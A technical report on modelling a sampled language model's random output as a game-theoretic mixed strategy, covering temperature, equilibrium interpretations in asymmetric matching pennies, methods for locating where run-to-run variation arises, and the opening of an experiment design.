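# Modelling a Sampled AI Policy's Randomness as a Strategy in Multi-Agent Interaction

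## What a sampled AI policy is and what game theory calls a strategy

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In some of these situations, being predictable is a disadvantage. If a tax office audits the same firms every year, the other firms can cheat safely, so game theorists usually recommend choosing at random, with suitable odds. The players in such models have mostly been people, firms and states. Increasingly, one of them is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece using random draws, so the same request sent twice can lead to two different actions. Anyone who has to predict such a system and respond to it needs to know whether its variable output is correctly treated as a mixed strategy, the game theory term for a choice by lottery.

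In this report, a *sampled policy* is an AI system viewed as a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs and then draws one output from that distribution. The *counterpart* is the sampled AI system being modelled. The *modeller* is the human or artificial agent that predicts the counterpart's choices and responds.

### From token scores to an action

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, give the formula with the sampling setting called temperature, T:

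pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature divides every score before the exponential, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). A low temperature widens that ratio and a high one narrows it. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-support agent has four candidate next tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

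| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The sampling software then lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, a pseudo-random number generator supplies a number in that interval, and the token whose segment contains the number becomes the output. The generator is a deterministic algorithm, so the same starting seed gives the same stream of numbers. The software adds the new token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the process repeats. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers the setting usually takes the top token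 and skips the draw.

Suppose a model must answer with one letter, and at temperature T = 1 the letter for an action called Top has probability 0.7 and the letter for Bottom has 0.3, giving odds of 7 to 3. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises Top's probability to about 0.84; doubling it takes their square root and lowers the probability to about 0.60. Neither the model nor the prompt has changed. A figure like "70%" therefore describes a model under a particular sampler setting, which the modeller may not know. Some commercial interfaces do not let users set the temperature, as Foster (2026) found in experiments for *Do Language Models Mix?*, and their providers do not disclose every sampler setting.

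Actions seldom correspond to single tokens. As *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out, "move left" and "move right" share a first token, so the probability of that token can't be used to predict the direction. A definition of the policy therefore has to map situations to actions. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) defines the policy using four components: a language model, its sampling configuration, a prompt template that turns an observation into a full prompt, and a parser that maps the generated text to a legal action or marks it as invalid. The probability of an action is then the total probability of all the texts that the parser maps to it. Changing any component can change the policy, so a new prompt template can change it even if the model's weights stay the same.

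Many current models also write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. They sample this text in the same way, token by token, up to a marker that ends it, and then sample the answer conditional on both the prompt and the reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, accordingly treat the probability of an answer as an average over the reasoning texts the model could still produce. From the start of the reasoning, that gives:

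P(action | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(action | prompt, reasoning)

where the sum covers every possible reasoning text. The average can hide a good deal. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts end up favouring Top, after which it answers Top with probability 0.99, while the other 30% favour Bottom, after which it answers Top with probability 0.02. The overall probability of Top is 0.693 + 0.006, or about 0.70. Yet at the moment of answering the model is never anywhere near 70/30. By then the draws that mattered lie somewhere back in the reasoning.

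Nobody can compute that sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations, and a reasoning text can run much longer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning text is an inadequate sample of what a model might have written, and they resample from chosen points in the text instead. In practice, the modeller estimates an action's probability from repeated runs.

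### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A *pure strategy* is a plan that specifies one action for every situation a player could face. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play begins. With a *behaviour strategy*, the player makes a separate random choice of action at each decision point.

The difference disappears in a game with one simultaneous move, because each player makes only one decision and so only one draw. For such games, the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over the player's actions, with a pure strategy as the special case that gives one action probability 1.

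The difference shows over two rounds. Suppose one player draws once, choosing the plan "Top in both rounds" with probability 0.7 and "Bottom in both rounds" with probability 0.3, while another draws afresh each round, choosing Top with probability 0.7 each time. Each plays Top in 70% of rounds on average, but the probability of two Tops in a row is 0.7 for the first player and 0.49 for the second. A player who remembers the first round can reproduce the single-draw pattern with a behaviour strategy that draws in round one and repeats the result in round two. By Kuhn's theorem, in any finite game where players never forget what they knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same distribution of outcomes. A language model may not meet this condition, since a model that starts each round in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier move unless someone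 puts it in the prompt.

A sampled policy most resembles a behaviour strategy, because it has a set of probabilities for each input and draws anew on each call. The match is imperfect because a decision point in game theory depends on what the player knows about the state of play, while a policy's input is a text. Two prompts may describe the same game but list the actions in a different order or label them with different letters. A game theorist would count these *prompt variants* as one decision point, but they are two separate inputs to the policy, and its probabilities may differ between them.

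A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the other players will do. Osborne shows that a lottery over two or more actions is never the only best response, because its expected payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs of those actions. If one action is better than the rest, the player should take it, and if several tie for best, any lottery among them does equally well.

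A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, but some have none in pure strategies.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. The asymmetric version changes one prize. Goeree and Holt (2001) tested it on students in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, and Foster later tested it on language models. Row wants to match and chooses Top or Bottom. Column wants to mismatch and chooses Left or Right without seeing Row's move. Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in units of a base prize u, with k greater than 1.

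| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. At Top/Left, Column gains by switching to Right. At Top/Right, Row gains by switching to Bottom. Column then prefers Left, after which Row prefers Top again. Any equilibrium must therefore involve mixing, and a player mixes only when both actions give the same expected payoff.

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoffs are:

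Left: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p

Right: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p

The expected payoffs from Left and Right are equal when p = 1/2. Right has the higher expected payoff when p is above 1/2, and Left does when p is below it. For example, a modeller playing as Column who assigns Top a probability of 0.7 expects 1.3 from Left and 1.7 from Right, so Right is the best response to that belief.

Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoffs are:

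Top: q × k + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + (k − 1)q

Bottom: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

Setting them equal gives kq = 1, so q = 1/k. In the only equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. With k = 4, Column plays Left a quarter of the time, Row's expected payoff is 1.75 and Column's is 1.5.

Each player's mix depends on the other player's payoffs. Row's odds have to leave *Column* indifferent, and Column's payoffs don't contain k, a prize only Row can win, so k affects Column's odds but not Row's. If k rises from 2 to 8, Row should still play Top half the time, but Column's probability of Left falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because Top becomes so attractive to Row that Row stays indifferent only if Left is rare. Row also has no private reason to play Top exactly half the time. If k = 4 and Column plays Left a quarter of the time, Row earns 1.75 from Top, from Bottom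 and from any lottery between them. Departing from one half hurts Row only once Column notices and adjusts.

The calculation treats the numbers in the table as utilities, quantities whose average the player wants to maximise. This assumption hardly matters for Column, who can receive only two different amounts, so, as Goeree and Holt note, even a risk-averse Column is indifferent only at one half. Row faces three amounts when k is not 2, and a risk-averse Row would have a different point of indifference, so 1/k is less robust than 1/2.

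Equilibrium is also a poor guide to what a given Row player will do. Goeree and Holt had 50 students, paired at random, play each version once for cash, with a base prize of 40 cents. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top 50% of the time in every version. When Row's prize for Top/Left was 80 cents (k = 2), 48% of Row players chose Top, but the share was 96% at $3.20 (k = 8) and 8% at 44 cents (k = 1.1). Column players came much closer to equilibrium. At k = 8, 84% chose Right, against a predicted 87.5%. With only 25 people in each role the percentages are rough, but sampling error could not explain a swing from 8% to 96%. A modeller therefore has to observe how the counterpart behaves, because the payoff table alone is not enough to work out its odds.

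### A record of 70% Top

In this example, the counterpart is the row player and the modeller is the column player. In the modeller's log of earlier cases, the counterpart played Top 70% of the time. What can the modeller conclude about the next case?

Under *literal mixing*, the counterpart makes a fresh random draw when it chooses, and plays Top with probability 0.7. On the *belief reading*, 0.7 is the probability the modeller assigns to the counterpart choosing Top, and that choice may already be settled. On the *population reading*, 0.7 is the share of prompts, copies or versions that result in Top, and the next case is one member of that population.

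## Three things a choice probability can mean

Game theorists developed all three readings before language models existed, to explain what it could mean for a person, such as a tax inspector or a general, to choose an action with probability 0.7 when nobody ever sees them toss a coin. Each reading met an objection. Some of these objections are weaker when applied to a sampled policy, and others are stronger.

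### Literal mixing as concealment

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern interpreted a choice probability literally, as the chance that a player's randomizing device selects an action. In their account, a player randomizes to conceal the choice. Someone who leaves the choice to a chance device can't reveal it before the draw, because it hasn't been made yet. In the asymmetric matching pennies game with k = 4, if Column discovers that Row plans to play Top, Column will play Right and hold Row to a payoff of 1. If Column discovers that Row plans to play Bottom, Column will play Left, with the same result. Discovering only that Row will toss a fair coin doesn't help Column, since Left and Right then both give Column an expected payoff of 1.5.

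Row has no reason to keep to the equilibrium odds, because any odds earn the same 1.75 against an equilibrium Column. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) makes the general point that a player in equilibrium randomises only to keep the others from deviating, and gains nothing by it. Aumann also finds it hard to believe that serious people settle important decisions with a coin. In lecture notes written with Ariel Rubinstein, Osborne adds that people who do randomise seldom resemble the equilibrium player. A tax authority, for example, wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and is far from indifferent between audit rates. A child playing matching pennies is mostly guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead them.

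Von Neumann had a different reason for keeping to the odds, which was safety. Giocoli, in *Postwar game and decision theory*, describes the minimax approach: a player who can learn nothing about the rival, not even probabilities, should assume the worst case and choose whatever limits the loss in it. If Row plays Top with probability p, Row earns 1 + 3p when Column plays Left and 2 − p when Column plays Right. The smaller amount is largest at p = 1/4, where both equal 1.75, so a cautious Row should play Top a quarter of the time. At the equilibrium odds of one half, Row could average only 1.5. The safe odds and the equilibrium odds coincide when k = 2, because the two payoffs in every cell then add up to 3 and one player's gain is the other's loss. For other values of k, safety still gives Row a reason to randomise, but at different odds from the equilibrium ones.

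The indifference objection is weaker against a sampled policy than against a person. It depends on the player reconsidering at the moment of choice and seeing no point in obeying the coin. A sampler doesn't reconsider; once the model has computed its scores, the software draws a token. Aumann discusses a similar case, in which a player can commit irrevocably to a lottery before knowing its result, and he treats the commitment as the action. An operator who fixes the model, the prompt and the temperature is roughly in that position. So a sampled policy can follow odds that a person would have no motive to follow. But this doesn't explain why the odds should be any particular number. If a counterpart plays Top 70% of the time, its training, prompt and sampler setting produced the 70%, and none of these need involve calculating what would leave Column indifferent.

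### Purification: the look of randomness without a lottery

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed how choices could look random even though no player chooses at random. Suppose each player's payoffs shift by a small random amount that only that player knows, independently of the other players' shifts. Each player then almost always has one best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to the others because they can't see the shift. In Aumann's summary of the idea, "nobody really randomizes". Harsanyi proved that in most games, as the shifts shrink towards zero, the frequencies of the actions approach the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Game theorists call this purification, because pure strategies replace a mixed one.

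Suppose that in the running game, still with k = 4, Row gets a private bonus of e·x for playing Top and Column gets a private bonus of e·y for playing Left. The numbers x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each player sees only their own, and e sets the size of the bonuses. Column assigns probability p to Row playing Top, and Row assigns probability q to Column playing Left.

Row expects 1 + 3q + e·x from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, and so plays Top when x is at least (1 − 4q)/e.

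Column expects 2 − p + e·y from Left and 1 + p from Right, so it plays Left when y is at least (2p − 1)/e.

A uniform number exceeds a threshold with probability one minus the threshold, which gives two equations:

p = 1 − (1 − 4q)/e

q = 1 − (2p − 1)/e

Their solution is:

p = (4 + 3e + e²) / (8 + e²)

q = (2 − e + e²) / (8 + e²)

| Largest possible bonus, e | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
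|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.7% | 21.2% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 23.8% |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 24.9% |
| Limit as e shrinks to 0 | 50% | 25% |

At e = 0.1, Row plays Top whenever x is above about 0.46, and Column plays Left whenever y is above about 0.76. Neither player randomizes, so Row always plays Top when x = 0.6 and never does when x = 0.4.

Column's bonus for Left, not Row's bonus for Top, raises p above one half. Column's equation rearranges to p = 1/2 + e(1 − q)/2, where e is the maximum size of the bonus. The bonus gives Column an extra reason to play Left, so Row must play Top more often to make Right equally attractive. At e = 0.5, two players who never randomise, each with a hidden bonus of up to half the base prize, would produce a record of about 70% Top, which almost matches the modeller's log.

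Part of this carries over to language models. In the example, x determines the choice and the modeller can't see it. A language model's sampled reasoning can act like x when it nearly determines the action before the answer begins. A detail of the prompt, such as which action is listed first, may also determine the choice.

The analogy fails because the payoffs in the table are the same on every run. When a model's reasoning text drifts towards Top, the prize for playing Top is no larger. Harsanyi's frequencies approach 1/2 and 1/4 only because every player takes the best available action at every value of the private number, so each player's threshold has to be a best response to the other's. Without that optimising, there is no reason for the frequencies to approach equilibrium. Reducing the hidden variation in a language model, for instance by lowering the temperature, can just as easily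 leave it playing Top every time.

Osborne and Rubinstein raise three further doubts about accounts in which behaviour depends on factors the player regards as irrelevant. First, people usually have reasons for what they do. Second, the resulting frequencies are fragile: if a manager's decisions depend on what the manager eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can alter them, along with the beliefs of everyone who deals with the manager. Third, economists who invoke hidden factors rarely identify them. The lack of reasons is less of a worry with a language model, since one cannot assume that a model ignores the order of two options. Fragility is more of a worry, because a new prompt template can suddenly change the frequencies. Hidden factors are easier to identify than in economics, because the modeller can often rerun the same game with one detail of the prompt changed.

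### The belief reading

Aumann dropped the perturbed payoffs. In his account, the players don't know what the others will do. In ordinary matching pennies, each player knows their own choice, considers the other's two options equally likely, and knows that the other does the same. He describes the game from the viewpoint of an outside observer, who treats the players' choices like any other unknown facts. The players remain free to do as they wish, and the probabilities describe only the observer's uncertainty. The modeller's 70% likewise describes the modeller's own evidence.

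Beliefs of this kind need not be consistent with one another, so Aumann adds two assumptions. The first is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given their information, which means that all players know this, all know that all know it, and so on without end. The second is that the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information does. From these assumptions he proves that the players' actions follow a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player who is told only their own action can expect to gain by switching to another. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

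The result depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann describes a zero-sum game whose sensible outcome gives the row player 1. Without a common prior, two rational players can both expect to win 3, because each thinks the choices are more likely to favour them. A modeller and a counterpart built by different companies from different data have no obvious common prior, so the modeller can't assume that their beliefs about each other are consistent.

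What would the players have to know for their beliefs to form a *Nash* equilibrium? Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, answer this precisely. They call a player's probabilities for the others' actions a conjecture, and they count a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability 1. With two players, three things are enough:

- both know the payoffs of both players
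- both know that both are rational, in the sense of maximising expected payoff given their beliefs
- both know the two conjectures.

The conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player needs to know that the other knows these things. With three or more players, the players must also have a common prior, and the conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger give counterexamples showing that none of the conditions can be dropped.

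If a modeller's conjecture is 70% Top, the two-player theorem implies that at least one of its three conditions fails. Suppose all three hold. Column gives both Top and Bottom some probability and is certain that Row is rational, so both actions must be best responses to Row's conjecture. That requires Row to give Left a probability of exactly 1/4. Row therefore gives both Left and Right some probability and is certain that Column is rational, so Left and Right must both be best responses to Column's conjecture. That requires Column to give Top a probability of 1/2, which contradicts the conjecture of 0.7. When the counterpart is a language model, the most likely failures are that it doesn't know what the modeller believes or that it isn't maximising the payoffs in the table, and the modeller can investigate either possibility.

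Rubinstein is less content with the belief reading. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists conventionally explain the word "strategy" in one way and apply it in another, which causes confusion. His lecture notes with Osborne contain a sharper complaint, that treating mixtures as beliefs makes the prediction weak. An equilibrium in beliefs implies only that each player takes some action that is a best response to those beliefs. In the running game, Row's equilibrium belief makes both Top and Bottom best responses, so the theory is compatible with anything Row could do, including playing Top a hundred consecutive times.

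The complaint is fair, but it applies to forecasting behaviour from an equilibrium, which a modeller with a log does not need to do. The 0.7 comes from past cases, and future cases can show it to be wrong. If Top turns up in 40 of the next 100 similar cases, the modeller should revise the belief, whatever the equilibrium is. The real weakness of the belief reading is that it provides no rule for deciding which past cases count as similar.

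### The population reading

John Nash gave a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) discuss it in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, and Weibull (1994) examines it in *The Mass-Action Interpretation of Nash Equilibrium*. Nash imagined a large population of participants for each role in the game, with one member of each population drawn at random for every play. The participants need not understand the whole game or reason about one another. They only have to learn from experience which actions work best. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that the players could be animals, or even flowers. An equilibrium probability is then the stable frequency with which a population uses an action, and no individual has to randomise.

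A population share can easily become a belief about one member. Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and if she knows those statistics, she also knows what he believes about her. The modeller's log is like the salesman's statistics. It records how often past cases ended in Top, and the modeller applies that frequency to a new case. If the log were public, a counterpart could know the modeller's conjecture, just as the buyer can know the salesman's.

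Actual populations may not settle at equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein report results for a game in which the column player pays the row player 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose A one third of the time. Of 2,049 people in the row role, 65% chose A. Of 1,780 people in the column role, 82% chose B, compared with a predicted 67%.

A population that settles at an equilibrium may also not stay there. Biologists ask whether an equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, which requires that any small group of mutants with a different behaviour does worse than everyone else and dies out. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game that amounts to rock-paper-scissors with a small payoff to both players for a tie. In its only equilibrium, each action has probability one third. A few mutants who always play rock do as well as anyone against the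 rest of the population, and they do better against each other because they always tie. They don't die out, so the equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable.

With language models, the population is real and consists of the prompts users write, the copies running and the versions companies have deployed. But its composition need not depend on which actions did well in the game. The share of Top can change because a developer releases a new version or a large customer rewrites a template for unrelated reasons. So a 70% share describes particular traffic over a particular period, and may not be a steady state. It can also combine very different groups. If half the logged cases came from a version that plays Top 95% of the time and half from one that plays it 45% of the time, Top's share of the log is 70%, although neither version plays it at that rate. The figure applies to the next case only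 if that case resembles a random pick from the same traffic.

### Randomising because the odds might leak

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine von Neumann and Morgenstern's concealment with the uncertainty that Harsanyi introduced. In their model, each player has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy. They prove that, in almost every two-player game, any equilibrium that meets a technical regularity condition has a close approximation in the new model. In that approximation, nearly every type of player strictly prefers what they do, which removes almost all of the indifference that troubled Aumann.

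As a simplified calculation in the running game, suppose Row thinks there is a probability t that Column will learn Row's odds, but not the result of the draw, and play a best response to them. Otherwise, Column plays Left a quarter of the time, as in equilibrium, and Row earns 1.75 whatever Row does, so Row's decision depends only on the case where Column is informed. If p is below one half, an informed Column plays Left and Row earns 1 + 3p. If p is above one half, an informed Column plays Right and Row earns 2 − p. Against an informed Column, Row's payoff therefore rises towards 2.5 as p approaches one half from below, then drops to just under 1.5 once p passes one half.

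With t = 0.1, Row's overall expected payoffs are:

| Row's strategy | If Column learns the odds | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Always Bottom | 1.00 | 1.675 |
| Top 49% of the time | 2.47 | 1.822 |
| Top 70% of the time | 1.30 | 1.705 |
| Always Top | 1.00 | 1.675 |

Even a small chance of exposure therefore gives Row a definite reason to play Top just under half the time. This also explains why the tax authority does better when taxpayers know its odds, provided it has chosen the right ones.

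Reny and Robson's players deliberately randomise whenever the best responses form a cycle, as they do in the running game. Reny and Robson interpret an equilibrium mixed strategy as a combination of the player's deliberate randomisation and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. The same combination can describe a language model, even if the model didn't adopt its odds for fear of discovery, as their players do. Suppose that half of the prompt wordings in use lead a model to play Top with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. A modeller who can't see the wording faces a random draw without knowing its odds, and the 70% overall probability of Top reflects both sources of uncertainty.

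### Why the readings agree in one anonymous encounter

Suppose the modeller meets the counterpart once, can't tell which prompt, copy or version it is facing, and can't influence the counterpart's choice. The modeller then needs only the overall probability of Top. To see why, write u(Top, a) and u(Bottom, a) for the modeller's payoffs from an action a. If the probability of Top is p, the expected payoff is

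U(a, p) = p × u(Top, a) + (1 − p) × u(Bottom, a)

On literal mixing, p is the chance that a fresh draw comes up Top, so p = 0.7. On the belief reading the counterpart may already have chosen, but the modeller gives Top a weight of 0.7 and Bottom a weight of 0.3, and the sum is the same. On the population reading, the modeller meets member i with probability wᵢ, and that member plays Top with probability pᵢ. The expected payoff is the average over members. Since U is linear in p, the average of U is U at the average:

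Σ wᵢ × U(a, pᵢ) = U(a, Σ wᵢ × pᵢ) = U(a, 0.7)

How the individual probabilities are spread makes no difference. In one population, 70% of the members might always play Top and the rest never. In another, every member might play it with probability 0.7. Osborne treats these two cases as equivalent because the chance of the action in any single play is the same. The half-and-half mixture of 0.9 and 0.5 also gives 0.7. In all three cases, the modeller's best response is still Right, which yields 1.7 against 1.3 for Left.

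The readings agree on the full distribution of payoffs as well as the average. Right yields 2 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3 on every reading, so a risk-averse modeller faces the same gamble. For the same reason, the outcome of a single encounter can't reveal which reading is true.

### What breaks the agreement

The proof relies only on the average, so it no longer applies if the modeller can learn or affect anything else, or if the payoff depends on more than one choice. The cases below compare a counterpart that makes a fresh 70/30 draw every time with one whose prompt determines its choice, where 70% of prompts lead to Top.

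**Visible cues.** Suppose the counterpart always picks whichever action its prompt lists first, and Top comes first in 70% of prompts. A modeller who can see the prompt plays Right when Top is first and Left when Bottom is first, and earns 2 every time. If the counterpart instead makes a fresh draw each time, with a 70% chance of Top whatever the prompt, seeing the prompt doesn't help and the modeller still expects to earn 1.7.

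**Repetition.** The counterpart has just played Top, and the modeller is about to meet it again with the same prompt. The chance of another Top is still 0.7 if the counterpart draws afresh, but 1 if the prompt determines its choice. The modeller can't use Kuhn's theorem to determine which case applies, because the theorem covers the patterns a player with full memory could produce, not which one this counterpart does produce.

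**Several copies.** Suppose two copies receive the same prompt, each plays Left with probability 0.7, and the modeller wins a prize only by choosing an action that differs from both of theirs. Right wins with probability 0.49 if the copies draw independently and 0.7 if the shared prompt settles both choices. The copies' choices can be correlated without any communication. Aumann observes that someone may expect two graduates of the same business school to act alike without knowing what the school teaches. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's counterexamples, all three players give even odds to each of the others' choices, and everyone knows this, but the beliefs still fail to form an equilibrium because one player expects the other two to move together, which separate odds for each of them can't represent.

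**Access to a copy.** A modeller may be able to run the counterpart on the same prompt before choosing, a setup game theorists call a simulation game. If the prompt determines the choice, one run reveals it and raises the modeller's expected payoff from 1.7 to 2. If the counterpart makes a new random draw on each run, the modeller sees only a different draw, and learns nothing from it if they already know the odds.

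The proof treats p as a fixed number, but p can change if the counterpart reacts to being predicted. Suppose the counterpart works out that a modeller with this log will play Right. Against Right, it gets 2 from Bottom and only 1 from Top, so if it wants the higher payoff it switches to Bottom, and the modeller gets 1 instead of the expected 1.7. A modeller who foresees the switch would play Left, and a counterpart that foresees that would return to Top. The probability of Top now depends on what the counterpart expects the modeller to do, so it can't be estimated from a log recorded before the counterpart had any such expectation.

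## Finding where the randomness enters

A log in which the counterpart plays Top 70% of the time fits all three readings. A modeller who can send test prompts to the counterpart, or to the same model under the same settings, can narrow them down. The basic method is to hold everything fixed and see whether the output still varies, then change one thing at a time.

### Where two runs can differ

Variation can arise in at least six places.

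| Place | What differs between two runs | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | The draw that selects the action | Set the temperature to zero or fix the seed |
| Reasoning before the answer | Earlier draws, which can lead to different arguments | Reuse one reasoning text and resample only the answer |
| Prompt wording and option order | The text that describes the game | Send exactly the same prompt |
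| Memory or user context | Stored facts, earlier messages, retrieved documents, tool results | Start a fresh conversation or replay the recorded context |
| Model version or routing | The model that handles the request | Name a dated version or run the model locally |
| Numerical differences | Rounding, which shifts the token scores slightly | Control the hardware, precision and batching |

Only the answer token and the reasoning depend directly on the sampler's random draws. Fixing the seed repeats those draws, but as Hydari and Iqbal note, it doesn't keep a web page or a database entry unchanged. Two requests that look identical to a user may also reach the model as different inputs, because the application may add remembered facts, retrieved documents or a list of tools. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend logging the full context as well as the final answer.

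The model itself can change without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may introduce a new version under an existing name.

Numerical differences are harder to notice. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Hydari and Iqbal cite work at Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes in batch size as a common reason output varies even at temperature zero.

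*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running each test question 50 times on several open-weight models, in batches with other questions. Token scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. The difference comes from the softmax function. With two options, it gives Top a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is Top's score minus Bottom's. Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but 99% only to 99.1%.

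Rounding therefore matters most when a model's odds are close to even. At temperature zero, it can reverse a near-tie, so the same prompt can produce either action even though the software makes no random draw. If the reversal happens early in the reasoning, everything after it may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures where two replies to the same question first differ. A modeller can use the same measure to check whether two runs separated during the reasoning or only at the answer, although an early difference may affect only the wording.

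### Resampling and varying the prompt

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the full input, the model version and the sampler settings, and start every run in a fresh conversation.
2. Send one prompt many times. If the action varies, the cause is the sampler, numerical differences, or something the modeller failed to hold fixed.
3. Write several prompt variants that describe the same game, and send each of them many times.
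4. Compare the variation within each variant with the differences between variants.

If the action varies across samples from a single prompt, the modeller can look for where in the sampling the variation arises. One option is to keep a reasoning text fixed and resample only the answer. Another is to cut the reasoning at chosen points and resample from there, as Macar and colleagues do.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a shorter version of the procedure. It puts each question to a model with ten random seeds and one standard wording, then with 30 different wordings at temperature zero, and compares the standard deviations. Temperature zero saves runs, but it distorts a comparison of odds. Two wordings that give Top probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 appear to reverse the model's choice completely, while two that give it 0.55 and 0.95 appear to have the same effect.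 The modeller has to sample every variant at the counterpart's own temperature to learn how wording changes its odds.

The variants must also describe the same decision. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. In matching pennies, the modeller may change the action labels or their order. Changing k would create a different game, and asking for reasoning in only some variants would mix two sources of variation.

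### Splitting the variance

Score each reply 1 if the counterpart plays Top and 0 if it plays Bottom. If the overall probability of Top is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). Suppose the modeller meets variant i with probability wᵢ, and the counterpart then plays Top with probability pᵢ. The variance has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ × (pᵢ − p)²

The first sum is the average variance within variants, and the second is the variance between them. The first equals p − Σ wᵢpᵢ² and the second equals Σ wᵢpᵢ² − p², so they add up to p − p².

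If the counterpart plays Top 70% of the time overall, the total variance of its choices is 0.21. If it plays Top with probability 0.7 on every variant, all 0.21 lies within variants, as literal mixing predicts. If it always plays Top on 70% of variants and never on the others, all 0.21 lies between variants, which fits the population reading. If it plays Top with probability 0.9 on half the variants and 0.5 on the other half, 0.17 lies within variants and 0.04 between them, so each reading describes part of the behaviour.

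Sampling error makes even identical variants look somewhat different. With 12 variants that have the same odds, the formula attributes on average about 2% of the variance to differences between them at 40 replies each, and about 9% at 10 replies each. With one reply each, every observed share is 0 or 1, so all the variance seems to lie between variants even if each reply is a fair coin toss.

Benchmark studies can also mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, padding and paraphrases to standard test questions. Changes that preserved the meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. But the team ran each version once, so they treat their estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound that may include sampling noise. That noise can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt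 Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), sampling within a model accounted for 33.7% of the variance in fluency, and prompts for 4.2%.

### The design of Foster's experiment

Foster collected enough repeated replies to apply the formula to the running game. Three of the six models tested have published weights: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are available only through commercial interfaces. Each model played both roles with k at 2, 4 or 8 and a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, for 18 combinations per model.

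The prompt listed both players' earnings for every outcome and described the opponent only as another participant choosing at the same time. It didn't mention equilibrium or instruct the model to randomise or to maximise earnings. The dollar amounts were hypothetical.

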